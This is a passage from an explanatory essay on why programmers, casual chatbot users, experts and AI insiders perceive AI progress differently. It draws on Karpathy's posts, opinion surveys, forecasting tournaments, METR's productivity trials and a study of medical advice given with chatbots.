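of what it was, so programmers can release 30% more software in the same time. They would have to speed up the other work to gain much more, and some of it, such as deciding what customers need, is hard to check.

If review is the bottleneck, an agent that writes code that maintainers can accept without much reading would raise output even if its SWE-bench score stayed the same. If most of the extra code is poor, adding agents would mainly give people more code to reject. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and rewriting. METR's note suggests using screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

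Downloads better reflect what users want, but they also depend on demand. People may already have all the apps they need, so twice as many new programs may compete for the same users. Downloads also miss software that a company writes for its own staff, and a repair that makes an existing program more reliable may not attract new users. For that kind of work, it would be more informative to follow projects for a few years and count how much of the AI-written code is still in use and how often somebody has had to fix it.

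## Who notices progress first, and whether they judge it correctly

Programmers judge AI agents long before anyone can measure how much of the agents' code is still in use. Their impressions differ sharply from those of people who mostly use chatbots. Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known explanation of this difference, publishing one version in April 2026 and a second in October.

### Karpathy's two groups

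In April, Karpathy responded to a claim that people's awe at AI depends entirely on how much they use it to code. His post, reproduced on Thread Reader, describes two groups who talk past each other. One group tried the free version of ChatGPT, often in 2025, and still judges AI by what they saw. They laugh at made-up facts and at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing the car-wash question. The other group pays for agents such as Codex and Claude Code and uses them at work for programming, mathematics or research. They have watched agents finish programming jobs they would have expected to take days or weeks.

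A casual user who switched to the best model would still see less progress than a programmer does. Karpathy writes that even someone paying $200 a month would notice much less change in search, writing and advice than in technical work. He gives two reasons: technical work offers rewards that a program can check, and it is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their effort into it.

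The two groups differ in both the model they use and the work they do, so comparing them can't show which matters more. A lawyer who pays for the best agent, for example, belongs to neither group. Karpathy mentions an event that comes closer to separating the two causes. Someone suggested to him that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, drew so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agentic models. If so, access to a better product can change opinions even among people who don't program.

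The car-wash question is a weaker example than it looks. Voice mode did run on an old model, and Willison reports that it gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. But Karpathy soon described the same failure in one of the best models of the time. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying in a talk that Claude Opus 4.7 can restructure a code base of 100,000 lines and yet tells him to walk to the car wash. Karpathy (2026) wrote up the talk in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* on 30 April, less than three weeks after his post. People who laugh at the mistake have therefore noticed a real flaw in current models, and they are wrong only if they conclude that such a model can't program.

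Karpathy did not work for a major AI company when he wrote the April post. He had left OpenAI in 2024 to start Eureka Labs, an education company, and he announced on 19 May 2026 that he had joined Anthropic, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026). He is there to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He therefore wrote the October post as an employee of a company that sells the kind of agent he praises.

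### Four groups in October

Karpathy's October post divides the world's population into four groups:

| Experience of language models | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Have barely used one | About 6 billion | 75% |
| Occasionally use a free chatbot | 1 to 2 billion | 20% |
| Use the best commercial models professionally, mainly for programming and mathematics | About 20 million | 0.2% |
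| Have access to unreleased systems inside AI companies | About 5,000 | 0.00006% |

These numbers are his guesses. IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, points out that they are deliberately approximate and don't come from a survey. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites independent figures from a Microsoft report, in which 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. About 5.3 billion people are in that age range, so this comes to roughly a billion users, at the low end of Karpathy's estimate. The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 16.2% across the global South, so where people live has a large effect on whether they have seen a chatbot at all.

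The figure of 20 million is harder to check. 凤凰网 also cites the investment firm a16z, which found that 4.5% of consumers in a sample of American electronic receipts paid for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1% a year earlier. If the sample were representative, about 12 million American adults would be paying. But many of them don't program, and the sample leaves out people whose employers pay.

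Karpathy's explanation also changed. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* lists three causes from the October post: the size of the tasks people attempt, the models' uneven abilities, and unequal access to free, paid and internal systems. Task size was not a main point in April. It matters because a question with a one-paragraph answer can't show whether a model could finish a project that takes several weeks.

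Karpathy's post is less dismissive of most people than the article's headline, which claims that only 5,000 people know how terrifying AI is. 凤凰网 reports that he understands why some of his non-technical friends find AI of little use in their jobs. Business Today quotes him as writing that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a small minority experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

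He also doesn't claim that the people with internal access fully understand what they see. He writes that people are still doing the "archeology" of the July break-in at Hugging Face months later, and that mathematicians may spend a while on the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

Karpathy earlier held almost the opposite view of who benefits from AI. When ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, he argued in *power to the people* that language models helped ordinary people disproportionately, while companies and governments lagged behind. The two views are compatible if hundreds of millions of people get a modest benefit and a few million get a very large one. But a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them about who is best placed to judge the technology.

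### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys confirm that experts and the public disagree about AI, mostly about whether it will do good. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts between August and October 2024. It recruited the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences.

| Response | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
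| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

None of these answers shows what a person thinks a model can do. Someone who believes AI will soon outperform every accountant may be more worried than someone who thinks it struggles with arithmetic. The public expected a larger effect on jobs than the experts did, which is hard to explain if most people simply underestimate the technology.

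Stanford's AI Index 2026 includes the same gap between experts and the public, so its comparison also uses opinions from 2024. Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 people on a similar subject. In *AI #161 Part 1*, thezvi summarizes the interviews as showing that people want good things for themselves and that they worry.

Some surveys test what people know about AI. In December 2022, Pew asked Americans six questions about identifying everyday uses of AI, such as email spam filters and fitness trackers, and 30% got all six right. In a 2025 poll for the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% said that ChatGPT looks up exact answers in a database. Many people therefore don't know where AI is used or how it works, but they may still judge its abilities correctly, just as someone can know what a car can do without understanding its engine.

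Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan came closer to measuring beliefs about ability in a 2024 study. They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether it would get another right, collecting about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. People generalised as they would about another person, so a correct answer to a hard question made them expect correct answers to related easy ones, but models often don't follow that pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made people overconfident in it.

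This helps explain both of Karpathy's groups. A person who couldn't work out how to get a car to a car wash would be a very bad programmer, so when a model makes that mistake, people doubt its code. A person who could restructure 100,000 lines of code would probably give sensible everyday advice, so programmers who see a model do this may trust it too much outside programming.

### Forecasts and outcomes

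Forecasts provide a better test because they can be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) and 80 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. Among other things, participants were asked to predict how well AI would do on three benchmarks and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

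Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The institute compared the forecasts with events in 2025 and found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to the results AI achieved on these four questions, and the experts about 25%. For an olympiad gold by 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

The experts' forecasts on AI were closer, but still poor. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens scores 1.91, and a forecast of 8.6% scores 1.67. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.5. A single surprising event can give a good forecaster a bad score, and all four questions depended on the same trend, so this is closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Across all the tournament's questions, including those on other subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate.

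The public expects even slower progress. In a later survey by the same institute, experts predicted that generative AI would assist with about 18% of American work hours in 2030, while members of the public predicted about 10%. Nobody will know for several years which prediction was closer.

People inside AI companies have erred in the opposite direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was right that the share would rise, but he expected it to reach 90% much too soon. Anthropic itself reported a share above 90% for September 2026, a year after that period ended, and few companies use AI as heavily.

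Insiders also disagree with each other. According to thezvi's *AI #191*, 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. The other 42% have access to the same company's models and don't expect it. Thezvi finds it crazy that so many don't, which shows that an outsider can be more confident than some of the people building the system.

The mood at insiders' gatherings is also hard to interpret. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a conference in Berkeley where an employee of an AI company compared the present to December 2019, shortly before most people had heard of Covid. A small, well-informed group sometimes does see something early, but people who meet at the same events also share assumptions. Understanding AI notes that people who consider AI practically useless were less well represented at the same annual conference.

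### Slower but feeling faster

METR's 2025 trial is the clearest evidence that someone can work closely with AI and still misjudge it. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. The programmers recorded their screens and were paid $150 an hour.

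Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39% longer).

Outsiders were even further off. When METR asked them to predict the result, experts in economics expected time savings of 39% and experts in machine learning expected 38%.

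The recordings suggest that some of the time went to waiting for answers and cleaning up code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they knew their projects so well that the model could add little. Their mistaken impression may have arisen because working with an AI takes less effort, which people can confuse with taking less time.

Sixteen people working on projects they knew thoroughly can't represent all programmers. Someone new to a code base, or writing a small program from scratch, might have saved time with the same tools. The trial's finding that programmers misjudged their own speed is likely to apply more widely than the 19% slowdown, because newer models don't make people better at noticing how long they have spent.

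METR began a follow-up in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported problems with it in February 2026. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which may have affected who joined.

Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

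Measurements understate the time AI saves when programmers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 600 minutes with AI instead of 700, and the measured saving is only 14%.

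The follow-up is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helped, but fairly good evidence that programmers' behaviour had changed. Their reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it made them faster, since the original group also liked using it while it slowed them down. After the trial, that group still estimated on average that AI had saved them 20% of their time, barely less than the 24% they had predicted beforehand.

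### Karpathy changes his mind

Karpathy's own opinion of agents moved a long way in three months. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked him in October 2025 why he expected a "decade of agents" and not a year. He answered that people didn't yet use agents like employees because "they just don't work", and that fixing their problems would take about ten years. The news coverage included Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*

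In late December, Andrej Karpathy wrote that he could be ten times more powerful if he combined the new tools properly. Futurum Group's *Karpathy’s Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint* quotes him as saying that failing to get this benefit feels like "a skill issue". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He thought that agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that month. He guessed that more than a tenth of engineers were having a similar experience, while only a few per cent of the public knew about it.

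The reversal is smaller than it appears. In the October interview he also called early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. He doubted that they could replace an employee, but the work he praised in January was code written under close supervision. He still warned people to watch agents "like a hawk", because they build on wrong assumptions and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

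Even so, he had worked on AI for years and used agents every day, and he didn't foresee the change two months before it affected his own work. He underestimated either the agents he was using in October or how fast they would improve, and an expert with good access can make either mistake.

Karpathy's later enthusiasm is also a self-report, like that of METR's programmers. But he says he mainly does more, including projects that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. A trial with a fixed list of tasks can't detect this. If he now builds ten small programs that he would never have written by hand, there are no earlier times to compare, and the programs' value depends on whether he needed them.

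### Why casual users may miss real gains

Most questions people ask a chatbot are easy for it, and have been for some time. Suppose someone compares an old model with a new one on everyday questions, and both do equally well on 90% of them. The choice between them is then a coin toss. Even if the new model gives a better answer to every one of the remaining questions, its share of wins is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%

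On programming tasks where the two models do equally well only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a win rate of 80%. By the formula used earlier for legal memos, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 400 comparisons, and detecting an 80% win rate takes about 11. Few casual users compare answers side by side even once, so they could miss a large improvement without being careless.

People who do compare answers may respond to style. Willison called Arena, the website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, the leading place for "vibes-based evaluation". In 2024 its organisers estimated how much votes depended on length and formatting, and length had by far the largest effect. The method adds a term for style to the usual formula:

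chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q + s)))

Here q is A's advantage in substance and s is its advantage in style. Suppose that when two models are equally good, the one with longer, better-formatted answers wins 65% of votes. Its s is then about 0.62. A model that would win 60% of votes on substance alone has a q of about 0.41. If its answers are the shorter, plainer ones, its s is about −0.62, so it wins only about 45% of votes and voters rank it below the worse model.

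In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation on Arena, where it ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd. The two versions probably didn't differ enough in knowledge to explain that gap. This doesn't prove that voters were fooled, because a friendlier answer can be a better one.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. Users can therefore mistake a change in style for progress, and they can also miss progress when the style stays the same.

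Using a chatbot also takes skill, as a randomised study of medical advice shows. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

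| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Many left out important details, and users couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

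All three models date from 2024, so the study can't show how people would do with a current one. A newer model might ask for the information these users didn't volunteer. But the study's main result is a gap that testing the model alone would never reveal. At naming conditions, the models alone were only about five points short of a perfect score, while people using them were more than 60 points short. A much better medical model could therefore leave people's results unchanged, and they would be right to say they had noticed no improvement.

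Some developments reach people who never use an agent. Lambert (2026) writes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that he could easily have avoided thinking about AI during several weeks away from work for his wedding. Yet many people brought up the break-in at Hugging Face, even if they didn't know what to make of it. The break-in showed them something about AI's abilities that their own conversations with chatbots had not.

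### What sceptics and enthusiasts can answer each other

A sceptic can point out that enthusiasts rely heavily on how productive they feel, which METR's programmers misjudged. Enthusiasts also often have something to sell. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, says that teams using AI well can produce up to ten times as much as others. IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* contrasts this with an October analysis by the economist Torsten Slok, who found revenue per worker rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Some vendors are cautious. In *AI agents still act like ‘Day 1 employees,’ Glean CEO says*, Kesslen quotes the head of Glean, which sells AI to businesses, as saying that nobody is close to replacing experienced workers.

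An enthusiast can reply that company accounts are poorly suited to detecting a change concentrated in so few workers. Karpathy's 20 million professionals are about 0.6% of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If they all doubled their output, and each had been producing five times the average worker's output, world output would rise by about 3%. If that rise were spread over several years, it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, even though each professional would have seen a dramatic change.

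The sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still say that a technology with so little effect outside one profession doesn't deserve the excitement. But that is an argument about how important AI is to the economy. Slok's figures are good evidence on that question but weak evidence about whether an agent can translate a large program.

Enthusiasts have a stronger reply when a sceptic relies on old evidence. The medical study used models from 2024, and METR's original trial used models from early 2025. Forecasters who relied on what seemed normal in 2022 predicted the olympiad result years too late. Sceptics who want to judge current models need to try them on something hard, preferably in their own field, where they can recognise a bad answer.

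Sceptics have the strongest case when enthusiasts appeal to systems that outsiders can't use. Karpathy may be right that about 5,000 people see abilities nobody else does, but nobody outside that group can check this until the companies release evidence. OpenAI's manuscripts provide some. 凤凰网 reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems, and that OpenAI's first release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. Mathematicians can read those, but to judge how often the model succeeds they would also need to see the failed attempts, which so far only people inside OpenAI can do.
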